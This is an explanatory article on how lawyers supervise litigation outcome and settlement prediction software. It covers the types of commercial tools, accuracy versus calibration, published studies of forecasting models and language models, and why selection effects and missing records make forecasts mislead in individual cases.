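# Human supervision of litigation outcome and settlement prediction tools in legal advice

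## What do these tools predict, and where do they enter legal advice?

An outcome prediction tool is software that estimates how a legal dispute will end, as a probability, a category (such as a motion granted or denied) or a sum of money. Lawyers use these estimates alongside their own reading of a case when they advise a client whether to sue, continue or settle. A qualified lawyer is still responsible for that advice, so they have to supervise the software by finding out what it predicts, judging how far to trust it in the particular case, and explaining the result to the client.

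Suppose a small supplier sues a customer for £200,000 in unpaid invoices, and the customer offers £130,000 to settle. The supplier's solicitor enters the details into a tool, which gives a 70% chance of winning, and the client asks whether to accept the offer. The figure can't help until someone establishes what "winning" means. It could mean surviving an early application to throw the claim out, proving that the customer owes something, or recovering more than £130,000. If the supplier proves the debt but comes away with £90,000, it has won in the second sense but would have been better off accepting the offer.

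### The merits assessment

The 70% enters the advice through the merits assessment, a lawyer's reasoned opinion on a party's chance of success and the likely award. The lawyer considers what the claimant has to prove, which documents and witnesses prove it, how the other side will respond and how much the court would award, and usually ends with a percentage or a phrase such as "reasonable prospects". Lawyers routinely make such forecasts. Solomonic's *Litigation analytics* points out that clients already ask their lawyers to predict the chances, the length and cost of the case, and the effect of a particular judge, barrister or witness. Solomonic sells litigation data and has an interest in presenting software as the continuation of an old habit, but this point is hard to dispute.

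Lawyers make the assessment several times during a case, using different material each time. Before issue (the formal start of a claim at court), they have mostly their own client's story. After disclosure, which American lawyers call discovery, they also have the opponent's documents, and a single email can make a strong claim doubtful. Before a mediation, where a neutral person helps the parties negotiate, the client needs to know when to walk away. An offer gives the client a definite sum to compare with the prospect of continuing the case, and often a deadline for deciding.

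Insurers and litigation funders want assessments too. An insurer may be paying for one side's lawyers or for the eventual award. A funder pays the costs of a claim in return for a share of the proceeds. Some have already turned to software. The Law Gazette reported a deal under which the funder Therium Capital Management would draw on Solomonic's data when considering cases, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* describes another funder, Mustang Litigation Funding, using a product called Theo AI to review and select claims. A funder with two hundred cases can accept forecasts that are right on average, but the supplier has only one case, which it will either win or lose.

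### Four kinds of tool

Commercial products require different inputs from the lawyer and produce different outputs, so a "70%" from one may mean something very different from a "70%" from another.

**Court statistics tools** count what judges, courts and opponents have done. The user picks filters, such as a court, a judge and a type of claim, and gets a tally. According to LexisNexis' *Lex Machina Legal Analytics Software*, the Lex Machina database covers more than ten million cases, 8,000 judges and all 94 United States federal district courts, and reports past findings, damages, resolutions and timing. For England and Wales, Solomonic offers similar records of the High Court, with commercial disputes going back to 2014 and charts that show how many claims succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. These tallies describe past cases, so if a judge has granted 70% of the motions of a certain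 type, the lawyer still has to decide whether the present motion resembles them. The vendors tend to say little about that step in their marketing. LexisNexis invites users to anticipate the chances of their next motion, and Solomonic puts its outcome charts under the promise to "predict outcomes".

**Models trained on past cases.** Here the software itself predicts the result of a new case, having learned from decided cases which features go with which results. Pre/Dicta, a New York company, sells forecasts of rulings in the American federal courts. According to a company release (Pre/Dicta, 2023), the user supplies only a case number or caption, and the model works from judges' biographies and other data "independent of case facts and legal precedents". The company's Pre/Dicta profile claims 85% accuracy on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the court to end a case at the outset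 because the complaint states no valid claim. LawNext's *Legal Analytics Platform Pre/Dicta Expands Its Judicial Modeling* (2025) reports that the company has since added forecasts of the likelihood of appeal and of reversal.

What the model leaves out matters as much for legal advice as what it covers. Defeating a motion to dismiss keeps a claim alive but doesn't settle who will win it. If a model reads neither the facts nor the law, a damaging email found in disclosure can't change its forecast, though it should change the lawyer's. The model can make predictions for newly appointed judges, who have short records, by matching them with similar judges. The company's Dan Rabinowitz said this reduces accuracy by only three points, in an interview for LawNext's *New Judicial Analytics Product Predicts Motion Outcomes with Claimed 86.7% Accuracy* (2022). Both the 86.7% figure and the three-point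 reduction come from the company selling the tool.

**Valuation tools** forecast how much a case will bring in an award or settlement. LexisNexis (2026) says its Lexis Verdict & Settlement Analyzer holds over 1.6 million records of verdicts and settlements, which users can narrow with more than 15 filters to see the range of awards in similar cases. Predict.Law is a newer product for American personal injury claims. At a meeting recorded in Stanford Law School's *Predict.Law* (2026), its makers said that a lawyer can upload intake forms and medical records and receive a predicted award in ten seconds, based on a comparison with more than 20,000 earlier cases.

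The meaning of a sum of this kind depends on whether it is based on verdicts or settlements. A damages award in a won case shows what the claimant got after the risk of losing had passed, while a settlement normally already reflects that risk. A lawyer who reduces a typical settlement figure to account for a 30% chance of defeat therefore counts the same risk twice.

Some products forecast both the chance of winning and the likely award. Theo Ai says its model estimates both, which makes its output the closest to what the supplier's solicitor sees on the screen. The company told Bloomberg Government that the tool is 95.6% accurate, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to who wins or to the amount, and, if the amount, within what margin.

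**General language models.** A lawyer can also describe a case to a chatbot and ask it to predict the outcome. Anthropic's *Claude per il settore legale* (2026) announced a litigation plugin for its model Claude in May 2026. The listed tasks include matter intake, chronologies, demand letters, deposition preparation and drafting briefs, but not forecasting results. A public copy of the plugin's intake instructions, Anthropic's *matter-intake*, has a field for the likelihood of an adverse result, rated high, medium or low using bands set by the legal department. If the department has not worked out its bands properly, the instructions are to use the lawyer's own instinct and note how little supports it, rather than "fake precision".

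A user can still ask the model for a percentage, and it will usually give one. That number may not be based on any count of cases, and it is evidence of how often an outcome occurs only if someone has compared many of the model's answers with actual results. Anthropic's announcement includes a connection to Trellis, a database of state trial-court records, so Claude may also retrieve court statistics like Lex Machina's. The lawyer then has to find out whether a given figure came from the database or from the model. OpenAI's *Usage policies*, which cover ChatGPT, forbid tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Commentary in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* treats that clause as a way to move liability from the developer to the user.

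One recent product fits none of these descriptions neatly. In March, American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator for construction disputes that an arbitrator would decide on documents alone. American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* gives August as the launch date and includes commercial cases in the scope. One party uploads the arguments and evidence for both sides, checks the software's list of issues, and receives a simulated decision with reasons. The association trained the system on its own case data and awards. No human arbitrator takes part, and the result is not binding. Wolters Kluwer's *The Neutral in the Machine* contrasts this one-sided design with a Swedish service, SCC Express, in which both parties put their own case. The one-sided design is weak because the supplier's solicitor would be writing the customer's defence. The reasons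 do give a lawyer something to challenge, which a bare percentage does not. But a single simulated decision conceals how close the case was, since claims with a 55% and a 95% chance of success could both come back as wins.

### How many firms use them

Nobody appears to have published a sound survey from 2025 or 2026 of how many firms use outcome prediction tools in merits advice. LexisNexis says, based on April 2025 data, that over 90% of the largest firms trust Lex Machina, but LexisNexis sells the product, and firms also use it to pitch for work and study competitors. LexisNexis' *Get the Big Analytics Picture* cites an April 2025 survey in which over 95% of law firm professionals agreed that data analytics are valuable to their practices, but this doesn't show how many use them.

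Higher-sounding figures sometimes come from the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates solicitors in England and Wales. Its *Risk Outlook report* (2023) states that three quarters of the largest solicitors' firms were reportedly using AI of some kind at the end of 2022. The report also calls "risk identification and prediction" probably the most common use of legal AI, but that category is largely routine compliance work such as money-laundering checks, with case prediction as a more advanced use.

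### What the percentage means

Four terms are enough to read most forecasts. The numbers that follow are invented.

The *base rate* is the share of comparable past cases that ended in a given way. If 1,000 claims for unpaid invoices went to judgment and the claimants won 600, the base rate for a claimant win is 60%. Lawyers can use it as a starting point before considering the facts of a particular case.

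The lawyer or the software must choose which past cases to compare with the present one, and this set is called the *reference class*. Suppose the supplier's customer says that the goods were defective, and only 40 of the 1,000 claims involved this defence. Claimants won 18 of those 40, so the client's base rate is 45% in that class, compared with 60% across all 1,000 claims. The narrower class is more like the real dispute, but its small size makes the rate less certain, and no formula removes this trade-off. By the usual 95% margin for sampling error, 18 wins in 40 is compatible with an underlying rate from about 30% to 60%, while 600 wins in 1,000 is compatible with a rate from 57% to 63%.

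*Accuracy* is the share of forecasts that name the right result. A tool that predicts 85 of 100 motions correctly is 85% accurate. Whether that is impressive depends on the base rate. If judges granted 70 of the 100 motions, someone who guessed "granted" every time would be 70% accurate without knowing anything about the cases. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence, because forecasts of a 51% and a 99% chance of winning both count as "win".

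*Calibration* is how closely a tool's stated probabilities match results. If a well-calibrated tool gives claimants a 70% chance of winning in each of 100 cases, claimants should win about 70. If they win only 55, the tool is overconfident at that level. A single loss doesn't show whether a 70% forecast was sound, because claimants should lose about 30 in 100 such cases even when the forecasts are well calibrated.

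A tool can do well on accuracy and badly on calibration. Suppose two tools each forecast the same 200 cases.

| Cases | Tool A gives the claimant | Tool B gives the claimant | Claimants who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 stronger claims | 95% | 80% | 80 |
| 100 weaker claims | 5% | 20% | 20 |

Both tools favour the claimant in the stronger group and the defendant in the weaker group, and both are right 80 times in each group, so each is 80% accurate. But Tool B's percentages match the results, while Tool A's are far too extreme. Suppose the supplier will recover either the full £200,000 or nothing, ignoring costs. The claim's expected value (the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability) is £190,000 at Tool A's 95% and £160,000 at Tool B's 80%. A client offered £170,000 to settle would therefore find the offer low on Tool A's figure and generous on Tool B's.

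Calibration is not enough on its own either. Claimants won 100 of these 200 cases, so a tool that gave each case a 50% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not help distinguish strong claims from weak ones. The makers claim accuracy of 85% and 95.6%, but these figures do not show whether cases given a 70% chance of success are won about 70% of the time.

### What the supervising lawyer does

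The supervising lawyer is the qualified lawyer who answers for the advice and decides how much weight to give a forecast. That lawyer needs to know which event the tool forecasts, what information it used and which past cases the forecast is based on, but doesn't need to be able to build such a tool. Without this knowledge, even a sensible correction can go wrong. Suppose an American lawyer knows that the assigned judge tends to deny a certain type of motion and lowers a Pre/Dicta forecast for that reason. The model has already used the judge's record, so the lawyer has counted it twice. A weakness in the pleading would be a better reason to adjust the forecast, because the model did not use the pleading.

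The lawyer must also be free to reject the forecast. A firm that sends every claim with a forecast below 50% to settlement, and lets no lawyer reopen the question, has handed the decision to the software, even if a lawyer signs the advice. The Solicitors Regulation Authority tells firms that they are still accountable for the outputs of the AI they use, including errors in advice from a third party's chatbot.

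When a lawyer departs from a forecast, they should record the decision and their reasons on the file as an *override*. In the supplier's case, the entry might record that the tool gave 70% for unpaid-invoice claims generally, but the solicitor advised 50% because disclosure had produced an email in which the supplier's engineer admitted that part of the delivery was faulty.

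## How accurate are the forecasts, and for which cases?

The best public evidence on ordinary civil litigation comes from a research model whose forecasts were right 61% of the time. Lera, Firouzi and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation*, trained and tested it on American cases that could end in a win for the plaintiff (claimant), a loss or a settlement. Pre/Dicta claims 85% accuracy for its product, and Theo Ai claims 95.6%. Those figures aren't directly comparable with the 61%, partly because it is easier to predict whether a judge will grant or deny a motion than which of three ways a lawsuit will end. The research model is not a commercial product and firms can't run clients' cases through it, but the paper describes how it was built and tested, so a lawyer can see which cases it got right.

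### A test on 102,721 civil cases

The researchers randomly sampled 102,721 cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the federal and state courts of 12 states. The cases involved torts (civil wrongs such as negligence), contracts, employment, intellectual property, business and corporate disputes, bankruptcy and property. A language model read each document and answered a fixed set of questions, such as who the parties were, what they wanted and whether a motion was pending. A more conventional statistical program then turned the answers into probabilities, making a new forecast at every filing from only what was on the record by then.

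Lera and colleagues trained the program on the earliest 80% of the cases and tested it on the latest 20% (143,444 documents from 20,545 cases). They also removed the document that recorded each case's result and everything filed on or after its date. These steps guard against leakage, which here means testing the program with information that did not exist until the case was decided.

Settlement was the most common outcome in the test set, and always guessing "settlement" would have been right for 45% of documents. The model was 16 percentage points more accurate than that. Both accuracy figures count documents, so a lawsuit with forty filings has forty times the weight of a lawsuit with one. Long cases were harder to predict, so the model's accuracy would probably be somewhat higher if each case counted once.

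The five most influential inputs were all plaintiffs' win rates in similar earlier cases. For each filing, the program found the 10, 50 and 1,000 resolved cases whose text most resembled the record so far, and calculated how often plaintiffs had won them. It therefore chose its reference class by similarity of wording, whereas a lawyer using a court statistics tool would choose one with filters. Information about the judge and the law firms added little, which raises doubts about the forecasts vendors sell based on judges' records. However, the researchers caution that a judge's influence may already show up in the results of the similar cases. They were also forecasting the final outcome of a lawsuit, whereas Pre/Dicta mostly forecasts single rulings.

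The model was far more reliable when it was confident. It was right for 97% of documents when it gave the plaintiff more than a 90% chance of winning, and for 95% when it gave more than a 90% chance of losing. But only about one document in twenty received such a forecast. Accuracy for the rest works out to about 59%, and it was around 50% in the middle of the probability range. A lawyer with a 65% forecast can't use the 97% figure to reassure a client, because it comes from much clearer cases.

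The model also predicted settlement too often and plaintiff wins too rarely. Its predictions of a plaintiff win were right 77% of the time, but it predicted a win for only 40% of the documents from cases that plaintiffs went on to win. It correctly identified 84% of the documents from settled cases, but only 57% of its settlement predictions were right.

A "loss" in the data may also be a settlement. Many parties settle privately, and the court's record then shows only a dismissal. Lera and colleagues counted those cases as plaintiff losses because they couldn't distinguish them from other dismissals. Settlements make up 34% of their sample, while an earlier study they cite estimated that about two-thirds of cases settled in two federal districts. Some of the plaintiffs counted as losing presumably received money. If a model trained in this way gave the supplier from the invoice dispute a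 95% forecast of "loss", the comparable cases could include some that ended with an acceptable payment. Commercial tools that learn from American court records have the same gap in their data, and a lawyer can ask the vendor how it has handled the problem.

### Entropy as a measure of uncertainty

Two forecasts can favour the same outcome and still differ in how much doubt they leave. Lera and colleagues measure that doubt by *entropy*, which is low when a forecast puts nearly all its probability on one outcome and high when it spreads the probability over several. The formula is

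H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + p₃ log p₃)

where the three p's are the probabilities of a win, a settlement and a loss, and "log" is the natural logarithm. An outcome with no probability adds nothing.

A forecast of 70% for a win, 20% for a settlement and 10% for a loss has an entropy of about 0.80 (0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23). Entropy is zero when a forecast gives one outcome 100%, and it reaches its maximum of 1.10 when all three outcomes are equally likely. The average in the test set ranged from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, so the typical forecast was about as uncertain as the 70/20/10 example.

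Entropy is easy to misread in a single case. A forecast of 50% for a win, 50% for a loss and 0% for a settlement has an entropy of 0.69, lower than the 0.80 of the 70/20/10 forecast, because it rules out one outcome. Anyone who acts on its best guess will still be wrong half the time. The researchers repeated their main analyses with a different statistical model and a simpler measure, one minus the largest probability, which ranks these two forecasts in the opposite order. The broad patterns stayed the same. Their conclusions about groups of cases therefore don't depend on the choice of measure, but a lawyer shouldn't tell a client that low entropy means a low risk of losing. Neither measure accounts for how much money is at stake.

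### Which disputes are hardest to forecast

Tort cases were the most predictable by a wide margin. Property and real estate, intellectual property, and business and corporate disputes were the least predictable. Contract and employment cases fell in between and did not differ measurably from bankruptcy cases, the researchers' baseline. State court cases were easier to forecast than federal ones. Cases with a company on either side were harder to forecast than those with an individual or a government body.

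On this evidence, the supplier's claim is moderately hard to predict judging by its subject, contract, and on the hard side judging by its parties, which are both businesses. This is a loose guide at best, because area of law, type of party, court and a few other characteristics together explained only 35% of the variation in uncertainty. The data are also American. When Lera and colleagues trained the model on one group of states and tested it on another, accuracy dropped to 54%. That drop between American states is a reason not to assume that the model's accuracy, or its ranking of subjects, would hold for a claim in the courts of England and Wales, like the supplier's.

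Some cases may be easy to forecast because nobody contests them. The researchers point out that many state claims are routine and that companies often bring them against people without lawyers. A defendant who is almost certain to lose may not respond, and the court then enters judgment by default. This would fit the settlement figures. About a quarter of the documents with the clearest forecasts came from cases that settled. The share rose to more than half at low to intermediate uncertainty and fell to about a third where the outcome was most doubtful. Part of this pattern comes from using entropy to measure uncertainty, since a forecast split evenly among three outcomes must give settlement about a third. The data also don't separate defaults from contested judgments, so the explanation remains a guess. If it is right, the model does best on cases in which few people would pay for advice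 on the merits.

Extra information helped least in the hardest cases to predict, where a lawyer would most want it. The researchers compared the full model with a basic one that left out the text of the filings, the similar cases, the judges and the law firms. The basic model was 58% accurate, only three percentage points below the full model. Among the most predictable documents, the two models disagreed just 3% of the time, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. Among the least predictable, they disagreed 45% of the time, and the basic model was right slightly more often. When two tools give a lawyer different answers, the disagreement may therefore mainly be a sign that the case is hard to predict, and the lawyer can't safely assume that the tool with more data is right.

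### Why more filings do not sharpen the forecast

The forecasts in this study did not become more certain as documents accumulated, although litigators generally expect a case to become clearer as the defence arrives, the judge rules on motions and the issues narrow. Average entropy, a measure of the forecasts' uncertainty, rose over time because the easy cases ended early and left the difficult ones behind. When Lera and colleagues compared cases of the same eventual length, entropy stayed between about 0.82 and 0.84 from beginning to end. The cases that would last longest were already hard to predict at the first filing.

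This finding concerns the public record. Parties know things that they never file, and the researchers also left exhibits out of the data, so the engineer's email in the supplier's case might never reach such a model. The result is also an average, so forecasts for some cases will have become more accurate and others less accurate. A solicitor can reasonably run a tool again after the defence arrives, provided nobody treats the second percentage as more reliable just because it came later.

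### What the Supreme Court figures are worth

Many of the best-known accuracy claims come from a very different setting, the United States Supreme Court. *The Supreme Court Forecasting Project* (Ruger et al., 2004) compared a statistical model's predictions with those of legal experts. The model used six general features of each case, such as which court it came from and what type of party had appealed, and ignored the specific law and facts. It correctly predicted the winner in 75% of cases, compared with 59% for the experts. *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2017) reported a model that correctly classified 70.2% of cases and 71.9% of the Justices' votes across almost two centuries of decisions. Aletras and colleagues (2016) used text to predict decisions of the European Court of Human Rights.

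The Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings* still quoted the 2017 figures in April 2026, alongside Justice Sotomayor's complaint that successful forecasts show the Court is "way too predictable".

Seventy per cent accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the Court chooses most of its own cases and tends to choose those in which the Justices suspect that the lower court was wrong. In the Term that began in October 2024, it reversed 41 of the 56 decisions in a test set compiled by Stiglitz (2026) in *The Predictable Court*. Predicting "reverse" every time would have been right in 73% of them. Stiglitz reran the two older models on that Term, with small adaptations, and compared them with a new model and a crowd of human forecasters.

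| Forecaster | Cases right, October 2024 Term |
|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 82% |
| Human crowd | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' model | 75% |
| The same model, using only facts known at oral argument | 73% |
| "Reverse" every time | 73% |
| Ruger et al.'s model | 72% |

The older models did about as well as always predicting "reverse". Stiglitz further trained a general language model on cases from the 2010 to 2023 Terms, using features drawn from the lower court's decision, the written arguments and the transcript of oral argument. The model made its forecasts as soon as oral argument ended and got 46 of the 56 cases right, five more than predicting "reverse" every time.

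The human crowd consists of players in FantasySCOTUS, an online league for predicting the Court's decisions. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) reported that they correctly predicted the winner in 76.36% of cases for the 2024 Term and 83.05% for the Term before. The crowd's score for the earlier Term was slightly higher than the model's 82% in its only test year. The model was tested on 56 cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its score runs from about 70% to 90%, which includes the crowd's score and the score from giving the same answer in every case. Stiglitz acknowledges that the sample is small. The crowd predicted individual votes more accurately than the model, at about 80% compared with 74%, although the players could read commentary and wait until shortly before the decision.

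The model was least accurate when the Court upheld the lower court, correctly predicting only 7 of those 15 cases. Stiglitz suggests that it defaulted to predicting reversal, the usual result, when the signals in a case were weak. It would therefore have been least useful to a client defending a win in the lower court. It also predicted only 6 of 10 criminal procedure cases correctly, compared with 11 of 12 about judicial power, though results for groups this small could easily differ in another year.

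Stiglitz also checked calibration, which the earlier Supreme Court studies apparently had not. The model's stated probabilities for individual votes differed from the observed frequencies by about six percentage points on average. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between each probability and what happened, was 0.17, where zero is perfect. Stiglitz compares this with a score of 0.35 for forecasting every vote as a certain reversal, which is a weak baseline. Giving every vote a 65% chance of reversal, the actual share, would have scored about 0.23. The model still beats that baseline, though by less, and this is better evidence of skill than its headline accuracy.

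None of these percentages applies to a commercial claim in a trial court. The Supreme Court has nine judges with long public records, the lower courts have already settled most of the facts, and the forecaster only has to choose between two results.

### General language models

A lawyer is more likely to have access to a general chatbot than to a model trained for one court. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued merits case of the October 2025 Term. The Court heard 59 cases that Term (Bomboy, 2026, *The Supreme Court in review*). Some predictions were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the conventional metrics overstated the models' ability.

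Their reason is that the Justices often divide along familiar ideological lines, so a model that has learned those divisions will get many individual votes right without analysing the case. Clients generally care about who wins, and a forecast can get most of the votes right but still name the wrong winner. If the Court splits five to four and the forecast is wrong only about one Justice in the majority, it gets eight of the nine votes right (89%) but the winner wrong. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, also distinguishes predicting votes from predicting winners.

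The four models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court later decided on narrow, technical grounds. A chatbot could easily make a similar mistake in ordinary litigation, giving a sympathetic claim good prospects because of its subject and overlooking a missed deadline that defeats it.

Results from prompting can look better than this. Stiglitz cites work by Haim and colleagues in which several general models correctly predicted the winner in 76% to 82% of cases from the 2023 Term, but FantasySCOTUS players reached 83% that year.

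In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) examined whether better legal reasoning would produce better forecasts, using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 22 freedom of expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They asked the model to decide whether the state had violated the applicant's rights and to give its reasons. They used three sets of instructions. The first left the method to the model, the second set out the court's approach step by step, as written by a legal expert, and the third had the model first work out the approach from the court's official guide. Three senior law students then compared the model's reasoning with the court's.

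The expert instructions produced the fullest reasoning, with an average score of 4.45 out of 5, against 4.22 with the guide and 3.95 with the plain instructions. The predictions did not improve along with the reasoning. The model was right in 82% of the 22 cases with the plain instructions and in 77% with each of the other two, a difference of one case. Answering "violation" every time would also have been right in 77% of cases.

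The model had information that a lawyer forecasting a live dispute would lack. It received the court's summary of the facts, written after the court had heard both sides, and a list of the precedents on which the court had relied. OpenAI's training data also ran to the end of August 2025, later than some of the judgments, so it may have included a few of the answers. Even with this help, the model did better than giving the same answer in every case by one case at most. A sample of 22 cases is too small to show that GPT-5.4 cannot forecast such cases, but the result gives a supervising lawyer good reason not to trust a percentage just because it comes with a well-organised memorandum. Raina and colleagues found the model's reasoning complete in structure but shallow in substance.

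Developers have released newer models than the ones tested. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 before Raina and colleagues finished their study, and they used it as one of their automated graders. The newer models may forecast better, but nobody appears to have published a comparable test of the latest ones.

### Tests of commercial tools

No one appears to have published an independent accuracy test of the commercial prediction products, such as Pre/Dicta or Theo Ai. The closest is a small experiment with three general legal AI platforms. *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (National Law Review, 2026) gave Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, Harvey and LexisNexis' Protégé the same instructions and the same papers from Chatrie v. United States, a case about a warrant that let police obtain Google location data for phones near a bank robbery. The predictions were published before the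 Court ruled, so no platform could have found the answer in its database.

All three platforms predicted that the Court would reverse the decision against Chatrie, two by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court later held by 6–3 that obtaining the location records was a search, according to Feldman. This matched the direction of the platforms' predictions, whereas the Associated Press had reported in its coverage of the hearing that the Justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants.

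The National Law Review article cautions that one case cannot establish reliability. Feldman puts the historical success rate of the party bringing the case at 66% or more, so a guess of "reverse" without any analysis was already more likely to be right than wrong. Agreement among the three platforms adds little, since they all worked from the same documents and the same prompt. Each platform was also run only once, so nobody knows whether any of them would have given the same answer a second time.

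## Why can a good model be wrong about this client's case?

A forecast can be right on average but wrong for a particular client. Suppose a well-calibrated tool gives a 60% chance of success to every claim that depends on what two people agreed over the telephone. In half of those claims, the claimant's witness is convincing and the claimant wins 85% of the time. In the other half, the witness is poor and the claimant wins 35% of the time. The 60% forecast matches the average across all these claims, but it is 25 percentage points too low when the witness is convincing and 25 points too high when the witness is poor.

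A good model can be wrong about a client's case because it never receives some of the evidence. Errors can also come from which past cases the developers were able to collect, changes in the law since those cases, and what the lawyer types in.

### Selection effects

Outcome data come mostly from disputes that somebody chose to fight, which differ from those that people settle or drop. *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984) gives the best-known explanation, and *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) sets out how Priest and Klein's model works.

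The model places every dispute on a line according to its facts. In a negligence case, the less care the defendant took, the further to the right the case lies. The law sets a cut-off, and the claimant wins if the case lies to the right of it and loses otherwise. The parties know the cut-off but not exactly where their own case lies. Each side estimates that position with some error and uses the estimate to work out the claimant's probability of winning.

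They then bargain. The claimant refuses any offer worth less than it expects from a trial, and the defendant refuses to pay more than it expects a trial to cost. They can't agree on any sum when

P(claimant) − P(defendant) > (C − S) / J

Both P's are estimates of the claimant's chance of winning, one made by each side. C is what a trial would cost the two sides together, S is what a settlement would cost them, and J is the sum in dispute. Take the supplier's £200,000 claim, and suppose that a trial would cost £60,000 and a settlement £10,000, shared equally. The threshold is then £50,000 divided by £200,000, or 25 percentage points. If the supplier puts its chance at 70% and the customer puts it at 60%, both would prefer any settlement between £115,000 and £145,000 to a trial. If the customer puts it at 40%, no such sum exists. (The formula assumes that each side pays its own costs. If the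 loser had to pay all the trial costs, which is closer to the rule in England and Wales, the threshold would fall to about 19 points.)

Selection happens because an error about the facts changes the estimated chance of winning more in a close case than in a clear one. In an example from Klerman and Lee, the claimant believes that its case lies exactly on the cut-off, so it estimates a 50% chance. The defendant's estimate of the facts is one standard deviation (a typical error) less favourable to the claimant, which makes the chance 16%. The 34-point gap would send the supplier's case to trial. If the claimant instead places its case two standard deviations on the losing side and the defendant places it three, the chances become about 2% and 0.1%, and the parties almost agree. Close cases therefore go to trial and clear ones settle, whichever side they favour.

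A win rate taken from trials can mislead a lawyer for this reason, as some invented figures show.

| Type of claim | Disputes | Claimant's chance if tried | Share that go to trial | Trials | Claimant wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 600 | 90% | 5% | 30 | 27 |
| Close | 200 | 50% | 50% | 100 | 50 |
| Weak | 200 | 10% | 5% | 10 | 1 |
| All | 1,000 | 66% | 14% | 140 | 78 (56%) |

A database of trials would show that claimants win 56% of the time, but that figure mainly describes close cases. If all 1,000 disputes had gone to trial, claimants would have won 66% of them, and a client with a strong claim has a 90% chance of winning. The lawyer doesn't yet know whether this client's case is close.

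Priest and Klein are better known for predicting that claimants will tend to win about half of all trials whatever the law requires, provided that both sides have the same amount at stake. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, proved that this follows from the model as the parties' estimates approach perfect accuracy. Real litigation is far from that limit. Priest and Klein saw that only about 1% of American cases reached trial and inferred that the other 99% settled, but judges end many cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds and say that it is often 20% or lower elsewhere. Most studies of trial win rates have not found a rate of 50%.

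According to Klerman and Lee, Shavell (1996) argued that any win rate at trial is possible when one side is better informed. Suppose a hospital knows whether its surgeon made a mistake and the patient doesn't. The hospital accepts a reasonable offer when the surgeon was at fault and goes to trial when he wasn't, so patients lose a larger share of trials than they would if every claim were tried.

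Studdert and Mello's research on American malpractice claims fits this account. Experts reviewed the files of settled and tried claims, and 10% of the claims involving medical error went to trial, compared with 23% of those without error. Klerman found the opposite pattern in thirteenth-century English prosecutions, from a period when judges unexpectedly took jury verdicts even in cases that the parties had settled. Juries convicted in 82% of the litigated cases and 37% of the settled ones. A third study, of contingent-fee cases in New York City, found little or no selection. Settlements closely matched trial awards once the researchers allowed for the chance of losing. A lawyer therefore can't correct a trial win rate by adding or subtracting a standard amount.

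Trial win rates still carry some information. Klerman and Lee reject, on theoretical and empirical grounds, Priest and Klein's view that the selection of cases for trial is so strong that nobody can learn about the law or the judges from win rates. In one study of employment discrimination cases, claimants' win rate fell during recessions, when people who had lost their jobs probably brought weaker claims. A difference between two judges' records can reflect a real difference between the judges, though it may also reflect which cases the parties let each of them decide.

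Parties and lawyers also create selection effects. *The Litigious Plaintiff Hypothesis* (1997), which used data on more than 200,000 American federal cases, found that individual plaintiffs went to trial more often than companies and won less often. It attributes this to individuals varying more in their willingness to sue. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* (2023) points out that a lawyer's high win rate may come from turning away weak claims. If a forecast rises when the client instructs that lawyer, the increase may reflect screening that nobody has done in this case.

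### Missing and mislabelled outcomes

Confidential settlements leave gaps in the data that modelling cannot fill. Counting them as losses, as Lera and colleagues had to do when the record showed only a dismissal, can badly distort a win rate. Suppose 100 claims end in 30 judgments for claimants, 30 for defendants and 40 settlements, and the court records 25 of those settlements as dismissals. A tool that leaves out the other 15 settlements and counts every dismissal as a loss will calculate a win rate of 35% (30 of 85 cases), even though claimants won half of the cases that a judge decided.

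Valuation tools have the same problem, because they can learn only from disclosed amounts. Researchers were able to compare settlements with trial awards in New York because they had lawyers' confidential closing statements. Without such records, a vendor can't easily tell whether the settlements it has collected are typical of the rest.

Even the public part of the record is unreliable. Lera and colleagues cite earlier findings that the codes courts use to record how a case ended are often wrong. Commercial databases also differ in what they contain. *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* cites a comparison in which researchers used several legal research products to count the summary judgment opinions one Texas federal judge had issued in patent cases. The counts ranged from nine to 32. A percentage based on nine opinions could easily differ from one based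 on 32, even if both vendors calculated it correctly.

The data that Lera and colleagues used also exclude disputes that ended before anyone filed a claim and cases that were still pending. A recently filed case can therefore appear only if it ended fairly quickly, and the slow, hard cases from the same year are missing. For a solicitor advising before a claim is issued, the first exclusion matters most, because the supplier's dispute has not yet been filed.

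### Evidence that the model never receives

The telephone claims at the start of this section differ in the quality of a witness, which rarely appears in a court file before trial. A solicitor who has spent two hours questioning that witness has information that the model lacks. The model also lacks documents that the parties hold but never file. Lera and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a case is hard to predict because the law is unclear or because the decisive evidence is off the record. The distinction matters to the lawyer because legal research may help with unclear law, but only the client, the witnesses or disclosure can supply missing facts.

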